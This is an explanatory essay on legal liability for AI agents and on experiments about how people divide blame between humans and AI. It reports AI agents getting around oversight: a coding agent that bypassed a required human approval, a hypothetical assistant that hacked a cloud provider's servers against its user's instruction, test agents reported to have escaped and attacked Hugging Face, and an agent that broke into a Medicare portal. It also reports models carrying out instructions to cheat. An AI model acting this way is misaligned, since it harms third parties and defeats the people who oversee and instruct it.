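The rules about the company and the seller carry over better to AI agents. A seller that has filled a year of paid orders from the company's account has the same reason to trust the next one whether a person or a program sent it. A court could also hold the company to the order without agency law, by treating the AI as a tool, like a fax machine, whose messages are the company's own. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, supports this approach by allowing automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed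 what they did.

These two approaches differ when the seller is new. Under agency law, the company can refuse the $800 order, because nothing the company did suggested that the buyer had authority. If the AI is a tool, the company placed the order itself, and its private limit is probably no defence unless the seller knew or should have known about it. A company that relies on spending limits would therefore be wise to tell its sellers about them.

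### Whether to adapt agency law

The case for extending agency law to AI is that it already deals with the problem sellers face when a representative exceeds instructions the seller never saw. Businesses and judges know the rules, which reward a company for making known the limits it sets on its representative. Desai and Riedl quote a call for society "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense".

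Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, oppose applying agency law directly to AI. Agency law manages human agents through incentives and penalties, and they see no point in managing software that way. They would use agency law as a specification, a list of harms for engineers to prevent and goals to meet. Engineers would do much of this prevention through application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program sends requests to another. For example, an enforced card limit would stop the $800 order, and nobody would have to argue about apparent authority. Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger than those the law has over a human agent.

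They also find that current computer science has no equivalent of a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build these duties into AI training. If the vendor of the purchasing agent earns a commission from one of the four sellers, the agent might buy that seller's paper for $450 when another sells the same paper for $400, and still stay within every limit the manager set. A human buyer who took a secret commission would have to hand it over to the company. But the AI receives no commission, and whether the vendor owes the company any loyalty depends largely on their contract.

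Technical controls could prevent many bad orders, but somebody still has to pay for the ones that get through. APIs may also give less protection against computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen as a person would. Desai and Riedl also worry that borrowing agency law helps people who want to argue that software is conscious. This seems a weaker objection, since companies have had legal personality for centuries and nobody thinks they are conscious.

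A sensible compromise would keep the rules that govern the company and the seller and replace the agent's own duties with duties on the vendor. IMDA's paper briefly considers agency law but concentrates on contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence).

### What the software said and what anyone knew

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that travellers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, published on another page of the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything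 on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it did not need to decide what authority the chatbot had. The case therefore leaves open what happens when a company has taken such care. The decision does not bind other courts, although few companies are likely to repeat Air Canada's argument.

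Mistakes in contracts are harder, because the law often asks what a party knew or intended. IMDA's paper came from a working group of more than 20 members, including lawyers, academics, officials and employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI. It suggests starting from the instructions given to the AI. When the AI does what the manager asked, a court can treat the purchase as what the manager intended. When the AI departs from its instructions, as with the $800 order, perhaps no person had any intention about that purchase.

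Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its systems off from outside market prices, so a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 had known about a mistake, grounds that can undo a contract.

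The majority held that, for a deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input), the court should look at what the programmer knew when writing it. B2C2's programmer had not known about any mistake, so the trades were binding. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the price was a serious error.

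An AI purchasing agent could raise the same issue if a seller listed a $450 desk at $4.50 and the agent ordered ten. Under the majority's test, the sale probably stands, because neither the vendor's programmers nor the office manager knew about the price. Even if the agent's log contained the sentence "this price is probably a mistake", it would not count as human knowledge, because no person had read it. Under the dissent's test, the seller can cancel, because any reasonable buyer would have seen the error.

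The working group saw problems with both tests. A language model can make choices that no programmer or user ever contemplated, so the majority's test, which is based on what the programmer knew, may let the company disown those choices. The dissent's test, which is based on what a reasonable trader would have thought, makes contracts less certain because the answer depends on what a judge considers commercially reasonable. Despite that uncertainty, the dissent's test still seems better for language models, because the majority's test relies on the knowledge of a programmer who never considered the price of desks.

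### Harm to strangers

Agents can also harm people who never agreed to deal with them. If an employee carelessly wipes a seller's database while placing an order, the employer is normally vicariously liable, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. If an AI wipes the database, the seller has to show that a person or company was careless, for example in giving the AI too much access, because nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. A company that replaces a human buyer with an AI may therefore become harder to sue.

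The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce identified an exception for non-delegable duties in its July 2026 statement on non-deliberate harm under English private law. A party that owes such a duty remains liable for its performance even after giving the work to somebody else. The Taskforce's examples, as Mishcon de Reya reports them, are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI causes the kind of harm the duty is meant to prevent, the employer or hospital is likely to be liable, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

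A non-delegable duty could help an employee with a back injury if the purchasing agent bought an unsuitable chair that made the injury worse. It would not help the seller with the wiped database, because a customer does not ordinarily owe a seller such a duty. Non-delegable duties protect people in particular relationships, so most strangers are not covered.

Criminals may also hijack an agent or use it in ways its developer never intended. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

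Libel has its own test. The Taskforce suggests that anyone who "participated in, or authorised" a publication counts as a publisher, and that this is more likely for a company that checks the AI's text beforehand or deliberately uses AI to publish statements in the course of its business. A company whose agent posts reviews of sellers could therefore increase its exposure by checking them first. It should still check them, because catching a libel before it is posted prevents the claim.

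### Foreseeing the harm without foreseeing how it happens

In negligence, defendants often argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. According to IMDA's working group, the manner in which the harm came about generally does not need to be foreseeable. The foreseeability of a risk of harm to the claimant helps to establish a duty of care, and the foreseeability of the type of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury, limits what the claimant can recover.

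This rule goes back to *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy suffered severe burns when one fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The working group applied the rule to a company that uses an AI trading agent. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial loss, if only through bad trades. So the company could be liable for the thefts.

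A lot depends on how broadly a judge describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" covers both theft and bad trades, while "loss from trading" covers only the trades. The working group accepted that the distinction between the type of harm and the manner in which it occurs can be hard to draw. It also expected that, as agents become more general, some would cause truly unforeseeable types of harm.

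Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who develops or uses one has foreseen and accepted that risk. They added that autonomy is a design choice, since someone decided to give the agent a web browser. This argument has some merit, but taken literally, it would make a defendant who foresaw only that "something unexpected" might happen liable for every type of harm, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

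The defence of unforeseeability should become weaker as more incidents are published. The group heard about a coding agent that needed approval from the head of engineering to release a fix. The engineer was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. The first company to experience this could fairly call it a surprise, but a developer who has read about the case can hardly do so.

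### A personal assistant that breaks into a server

The working group also considered a hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y that can operate a computer. She keeps her card and contact details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and tells the assistant to check with her before any sensitive or high-impact action that she has not already authorised. She asks it to enrol her in a popular class when enrolment opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into Z's servers to get her details. Z suffers further downtime and loses money. Other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

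The assistant's written reasoning shows that it recognised the action as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Z and its customers could try to sue several parties for negligence. The group started from what each party controlled and asked what reasonable care might have required.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
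|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and safety tests | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | The software that carries out clicks and typing | Possibly block websites known to be harmful |
| Company Y | The finished assistant | Test it for disobedience and illegal acts; add approval features; disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions | Ask the assistant to check with her; perhaps monitor its work |
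| Z | Its own servers | Keep up standard security; perhaps keep agents out |

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She gave the right instruction, and expecting her to watch the assistant all night would defeat the purpose of having one.

A negligence claim against Y would have to establish both a duty of care and a breach of it. Harm to Z and its customers was foreseeable in a general way, but a duty of care also requires a sufficiently close relationship. Y had no particular connection with them, and a judge may be reluctant to impose a duty towards everyone. Breach would also be difficult to prove, because there is no settled standard for how many safeguards are enough.

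The assistant's reasoning helps Alice on causation. Her instruction appears in that reasoning, but the assistant disregarded it, so a better-worded instruction would probably have changed nothing. A court would first have to decide, however, whether to trust the reasoning as an account of why the assistant acted. The defendants could also argue that the losses were too remote, because hacking was an abnormal escalation for a tool that books classes.

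Y also warns in its terms that the assistant may take unexpected actions, and makes users responsible for them. Z and its customers never agreed to those terms, so the terms do not bind them contractually. The group thought, however, that such a disclaimer might still affect whether Y owed a duty of care, or how far the duty extended. Giving it that effect would be hard to justify against people who never had a chance to read it.

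The group recognised that the break-in could have happened even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, a negligence claim fails.

Under strict liability, Z would not have to prove that anyone was careless. In one version the group considered, the model developer, Y and other defined parties share liability, and Z can claim from any of them. In another, the law names one party to pay first. If Z lost $90,000, Y might pay the full amount at once and later recover $50,000 from the model developer. Z would get its money without having to work out whose part of the system failed, though Y and the developer might spend years disputing how to divide the loss.

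Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about water that escaped from a reservoir and flooded a mine. Under its rule, landowners who bring something dangerous onto their land can be liable if it escapes, even if they were not negligent. Others objected to classing AI agents as dangerous things, and the comparison is certainly an odd fit for an assistant that books classes.

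Critics in the group also feared that strict liability would have no clear boundary, because harm from an agent can spread unpredictably, and that firms might avoid some markets as a result. They worried that it would treat careful and careless developers alike. This second worry seems overstated, because a developer whose precautions work will pay for fewer incidents, and a judge can consider each party's conduct when dividing the damages.

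The concern about boundaries is more serious, and the group discussed several ways to address it. Lawmakers could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, cap damages, or limit how far down the chain of harm liability reaches. A limit of one step would cover Z, whose servers the assistant attacked, but perhaps not the customers whose identities criminals later stole. Lawmakers could instead keep negligence but presume fault unless the defendant disproves it. This would help victims who struggle to prove fault, but not when every party can show that it took care.

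### The EU's product rules

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers damage caused by defects in AI systems that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026, as IMDA notes. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Judges can presume the defect or the link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

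The Directive would do little for the victims in Alice's case. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Z. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own. For the same reasons, a company could not use the Directive to recover the cost of an unwanted $800 order. A person injured by a defective household robot would have a much better claim.

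Developers are still generally not liable for a defect that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed. This defence matters for unpredictable systems, although member states can remove it in certain cases. The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but has since dropped it, according to Mishcon de Reya.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) limits the defences available to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff. Under section 1714.46, which the bill added to the state's Civil Code, the defendant may not plead that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants may still use any other defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability,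 and argue that somebody else was at fault.

The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts fairly describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". If a company's AI purchasing agent wiped a seller's database, the company could not escape liability by saying that the agent acted by itself. It could still use a log of the agent's surprising behaviour to argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage, and the seller would still need to show that the company owed it a duty and breached it. The rule is most useful against a defendant who claims that the AI's independent decision broke the link between the defendant's own carelessness and the harm.

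### Whom people pursue after an incident

The rule soon came up in a lawsuit. In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on section 1714.46 to block the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

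Section 1714.46 does not solve all of LASST's problems. The group also relies on California's computer crime law, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It therefore still has to show that a person had the required knowledge, much as the judges in *Quoine* looked to the programmer. LASST was also not the company that the agents attacked, but it says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. It wants an injunction that would change how OpenAI develops its models.

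In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI's operating company, the foundation behind it and up to 100 parties yet to be named, in a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He claims unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires the state to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed warning signs in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

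No court has yet tested these allegations, but they show how a plaintiff can avoid arguing about what an AI decided by focusing on what people decided beforehand. According to the attorney general, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents before the attack would be strong evidence that it was foreseeable, but later ones would not.

In Australia, the response so far has been mostly political. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. The task was harmless, but the agent went wrong in carrying it out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and emailed the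 agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach and the delay with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a forensic investigation followed, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. This is a kind of accountability, because a government demanded an explanation and can impose consequences later. But it could begin only after OpenAI had searched its own records and decided to report what it found.

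In both incidents, people sought to hold OpenAI responsible. That was easier than usual because OpenAI had developed the agents and was also running them for its own purposes. Nobody had to divide responsibility among a model developer, a vendor and a customer like Alice. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whom a court would hold liable if an office manager's purchasing agent attacked a seller.

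### When everyone took care

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The question is least settled when there is a legal responsibility gap, where every party took reasonable care but the agent still caused a type of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

Few of the rules described above cover it. Negligence requires a lack of care, and California's rule still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A non-delegable duty might cover an injured employee or patient, and the Product Liability Directive might cover a physical injury if the claimant can show a defect, but someone in Z's position could rely on neither.

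IMDA's working group listed considerations that could guide the choice of who should pay, but did not settle the question. They include how clearly each party disclosed the agent's limits, whether anyone had insurance, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and whether those who bear the risk also share in the benefits. The last consideration favours Z's customers, because they gained nothing from Alice's assistant and had no say in how it worked, while Y sold it and Alice enjoyed the convenience.

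Making Y pay can still act as a deterrent, even though by assumption Y took every precaution it reasonably should have, because Y also decides how much autonomy to give the assistant and how many people to sell it to. If Y has to pay for harms it could not reasonably have prevented, it has a reason to consider whether a class-booking assistant needs such free use of a computer. Y can also spread the cost among its users. With a million users and five such incidents a year, each costing $200,000, that would be $1 per user a year.

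That calculation needs a record of past incidents. It works for harms that are hard to predict individually but fairly regular in total. It fails for the first disaster of a new kind, which could exceed what Y or its insurer had set aside. A cap on Y's liability would keep Y solvent but leave some victims unpaid, unless the state covered the rest. If lawmakers do nothing, negligence law leaves the whole loss with Z and its customers.

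## How people assign responsibility in each arrangement

In American courts, ordinary people on a jury usually decide whether a defendant was negligent. Managers make similar judgments when they discipline staff, as do customers when they complain. To study these judgments, researchers mostly describe an invented mistake and ask people whom they blame. In some experiments, participants can also take real money from each other.

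### An AI as a teammate in lending

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 English-speaking adults about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. Some participants read about an employee working with an AI system, and others about an employee working with a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not show which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more of it to the employee. In some versions, they imagined that they were the employee.

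| Mistake | Participants | Who the employee was | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 302 | The participant | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Falsified finances | 602, shared with the next row | Someone else | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans beyond applicants' means | 296 | The participant | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
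| Discrimination | 601, shared with the next row | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination | | The participant | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference between the two scores, measured in standard deviations. In every version, people assigned the employee more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one, by about 10 points on average. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

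The effect also appeared when participants judged themselves, although nothing suggested that they had done anything wrong. In the last experiment, participants judged themselves less harshly than another employee, but the AI raised both scores by about the same amount.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is perceived autonomy, meaning how much freedom each team member seems to have to make their own choices. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee's autonomy about 18 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one. A statistical analysis linked 5.3 points (44 percent) of the 12.2-point effect on responsibility to perceived autonomy and left the rest unexplained. Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI did not make participants feel their self-worth was threatened. They did think the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but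 this did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

The evidence for autonomy is only suggestive, because participants rated it after they had assigned responsibility, on similar sliders. Someone who had just blamed the employee might have described the employee as free to choose in order to be consistent. A better test would vary how much freedom the AI had and check whether the blame shifted.

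The scenarios were also imagined and came from a single industry, and the researchers did not preregister the experiments by publishing their plans in advance. The slider offered only two parties to blame, so participants who thought the bank or the developer was at fault could not say so.

Nyilasy and colleagues say an even split would have been the rational answer, which is true if "responsible" means "likely to have caused the mistake". A participant who took it to mean "the one who should explain this" had a good reason to choose the employee, because an AI cannot answer for anything. The scenarios included no rule for combining the two judgments, so they do not directly test weighted ownership.

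### Drivers who share control with a car

A partly automated car also has two parties that can each prevent a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a standby driver, which was meant to step in if the main driver made an error. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In every scenario, the car killed someone. Participants rated each driver separately from 0 to 100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

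In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever swerved. In the first experiment, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points, with little difference between human and machine drivers.

In other stories, both drivers were at fault because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. When a person and a machine shared the driving in these stories, the person's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's. Machines were held less responsible when they shared the job with a person, scoring 57 as main driver and 53 as standby, compared with 68 when machines filled both roles.

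The 17-point gap shrank to 10.7 points among 375 people when the researchers presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same kind of article. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. Their largest sample gives this worry little support, since those participants still gave the machine about 66 points out of 100.

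Public reactions to real crashes can be harsher on the driver. Awad and colleagues recall that after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though nobody found evidence for it.

In these stories, the human driver could have prevented the crash. Niek Beckers and colleagues asked about drivers who were less able to, because people find it hard to stay alert while a car mostly drives itself. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* reports that participants recognised that these drivers were less able to avoid a crash but still mainly blamed them. This is closer to a moral crumple zone than anything Awad and colleagues found.

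### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI's opinion available is in much the same position as a loan officer with the final word. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed. Just over 56 percent sided with the patient when the case description mentioned no AI, compared with 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

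The radiologist missed the same bleed each time, but we can reasonably expect more of a radiologist whose software flagged the scan, because the flag is a reason to look again. However, the mock jurors knew that the AI was right, and the radiologist did not. If most of an AI's flags are false alarms, a careful radiologist will dismiss many of them and occasionally be wrong.

Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, a third of those told its false omission rate (how often its negative results are wrong) sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not told. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is nearly perfect, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know otherwise. That does not explain this result very well, because the radiologist had agreed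 with the AI, and agreeing with a seemingly perfect AI should be a better excuse than agreeing with one known to make mistakes. Perhaps participants learned from the error rate that bleeds are easy to miss.

The radiologist's workflow also affected how often people sided with the patient. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a scan that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had wrongly cleared. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 did (53 percent). The experiment cannot show whether the independent first reading or the extra reading made the difference, because it did not test them separately.

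For a bank, this suggests that recording an estimate before seeing the model's forecast might protect an officer whose disagreement with the model turns out to be a mistake, as well as preventing double counting. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists already face pressure not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

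In Germany, judges decide malpractice cases without juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Doctors might judge a colleague differently from laypeople. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgments of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in a preregistered experiment. Each participant read about a cancer patient whose condition worsened after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

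| AI's advice and doctor's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it got similar ratings. Because the sample of physicians was small, their ratings of the two could still differ by more than half a point.

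These ratings suggest that malpractice law is less likely to discourage doctors from following an AI that departs from standard care than some legal scholars had feared. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which reports the earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults that Tacconelli and colleagues set out to replicate, also had results favourable to doctors who accepted AI advice. The greater danger may be that doctors follow the AI because it is legally safer for them, even when they have good reasons to disagree.

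### People who let a machine cheat for them

Delegation can change how the delegator behaves as well as how others react, since people may let an AI do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the main task, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

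In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | 50% |
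| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the form of instruction in almost the same way.

Köbis and colleagues think that examples and goals make cheating easier because people can profit from a lie without having to state it. This is probably part of the explanation but not all of it, because honesty also fell by about 20 points when participants had to write explicit rules, which meant stating any lie outright. The researchers had not expected this fall, and they found no clear pattern in the moral emotions participants reported. The dial's five intermediate settings gave people several ways to cheat a little, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the actual numbers reported.

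An office manager could do something similar by telling a purchasing agent only to "get our costs down". The agent might then claim refunds for goods that arrived in perfect condition. The manager never asked for a false claim, but may have preferred not to know how the agent would save the money.

Participants did not cheat more just because the agent was a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the human and the AI. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, participants intended AI agents to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents 85.0 percent.

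Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task. Adding a strongly worded ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, a company that replaces its human buyer with an AI could lose an employee who would have refused an instruction to cheat.

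### How others judge the delegator

Köbis and colleagues did not measure what other people thought of the delegators. Bartling and Fischbacher had already done so for people who delegated to another person, in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). Students in groups of four divided 20 points worth about $2.40 each. The first player could give everyone five points, give the first two players nine each and the other two one each, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven points in total from the rest of the group.

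If the second player chose the unfair split, the victims punished the second player and hardly punished the first. First players delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not, so avoiding blame was one of their motives. About 40 percent of second players chose the unfair split, so a first player who delegated could expect 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 5 for being fair. In the die-rolling experiments, by contrast, no other player could punish a cheat, so fear of punishment cannot explain why people cheated more through a machine.

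People can shift blame even to a delegate who had no fair option. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people who acted selfishly through an intermediary got less punishment than those who did so directly, and the intermediary got more, even when the intermediary could only choose between two unfair outcomes. A loan officer who can choose the reason for a refusal but cannot approve the loan is in a similar position.

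The evidence on machine delegates is mixed. In one version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the first player could leave the choice to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair split. This shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to a person did. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found the opposite with an algorithm. Their participants solved puzzles that determined another player's pay, and could use a delegate's answers instead of their own. The delegate was either another participant or an equally accurate algorithm. After a bad result, the affected players treated the delegator better if the algorithm had failed than if a person had.

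Two differences between the experiments might explain this. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first players stood to gain from the unfair outcome, so using a die may have looked like an excuse. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, the delegator's pay did not depend on the puzzles, and the failure was an ordinary mistake. The experiments also differed in whom participants could punish. In the sharing game, a human delegate could take the punishment in place of the first player, but a die could not. In the puzzle experiment, participants could punish only the delegator, whichever delegate had failed.

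The participants in Feier and colleagues' study did not seem to anticipate the advantage, since they delegated to the algorithm about as often as to a person. That may change as people gain experience with AI agents. When Bartling and Fischbacher had students play their game ten times, delegation became more common as they played.

### Why some studies blame the machine and others the human

Some of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. In the first lending experiment, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 48 on average, putting slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. Participants with a human teammate took less responsibility, giving themselves 41. A researcher could accurately report either that people held the AI more responsible than themselves, or that working with an AI rather than a human made them take more responsibility.

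The scores also varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with about 29 if everyone had picked a number at random. Many participants must therefore have chosen a score near one end of the slider, with some blaming mostly themselves and others mostly the AI.

The driving studies also seem to conflict. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that machine drivers received more blame than human drivers, although humans received more in other studies Awad had worked on. A machine's rating depends heavily on whether a human shares the driving. In Awad and colleagues' second experiment, a machine scored 76 when it drove alone, 60 when a human was on standby, and 49 when it was on standby for a human. Studies of machines driving alone are therefore likely to find more blame for the machine than studies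 of shared control.

Who is judging has a less consistent effect. Americans, Germans and German physicians showed similar patterns when rating doctors who used AI. In the lending experiments, participants who imagined themselves as the employee gave lower scores, but the AI still had an effect. However, the gap between human and machine drivers shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6 when Awad and colleagues used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample. A result from a few hundred online volunteers may not hold for the general public.

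When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. They tended to blame the human when both had failed or when nobody knew which had. Nyilasy and colleagues emphasise uncertainty about the cause, but the tendency does not require it, because it also appeared when Awad and colleagues told participants exactly what each driver had done.

Nyilasy and colleagues also think that presenting the AI as a teammate mattered, since earlier studies often treated it as a separate tool that people were quick to blame. None of the experiments described here tested this by changing only the AI's description. The radiology results count somewhat against it, because mock jurors were harsh on a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that was plainly an aid. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same lending mistake and calling the AI "software"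 for half of them and "a member of the team" for the rest.

Results also depend on whether people are asked to rate responsibility or to assign punishment. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), participants thought people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice were more responsible than those who did so on a human's advice, but they punished both equally. Real money can also change how people say they feel. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which participants' choices affected others' pay. These participants felt about as responsible and guilty with a machine partner as with a human one, unlike the participants who imagined working at a bank.

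### Predicting blame and deserving it

Most malpractice claims settle out of court, so what lawyers expect from a jury can affect how much a patient receives. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology follow-up, told Penn State that these findings could help hospitals decide whether to buy an AI, how doctors should use it and when to settle.

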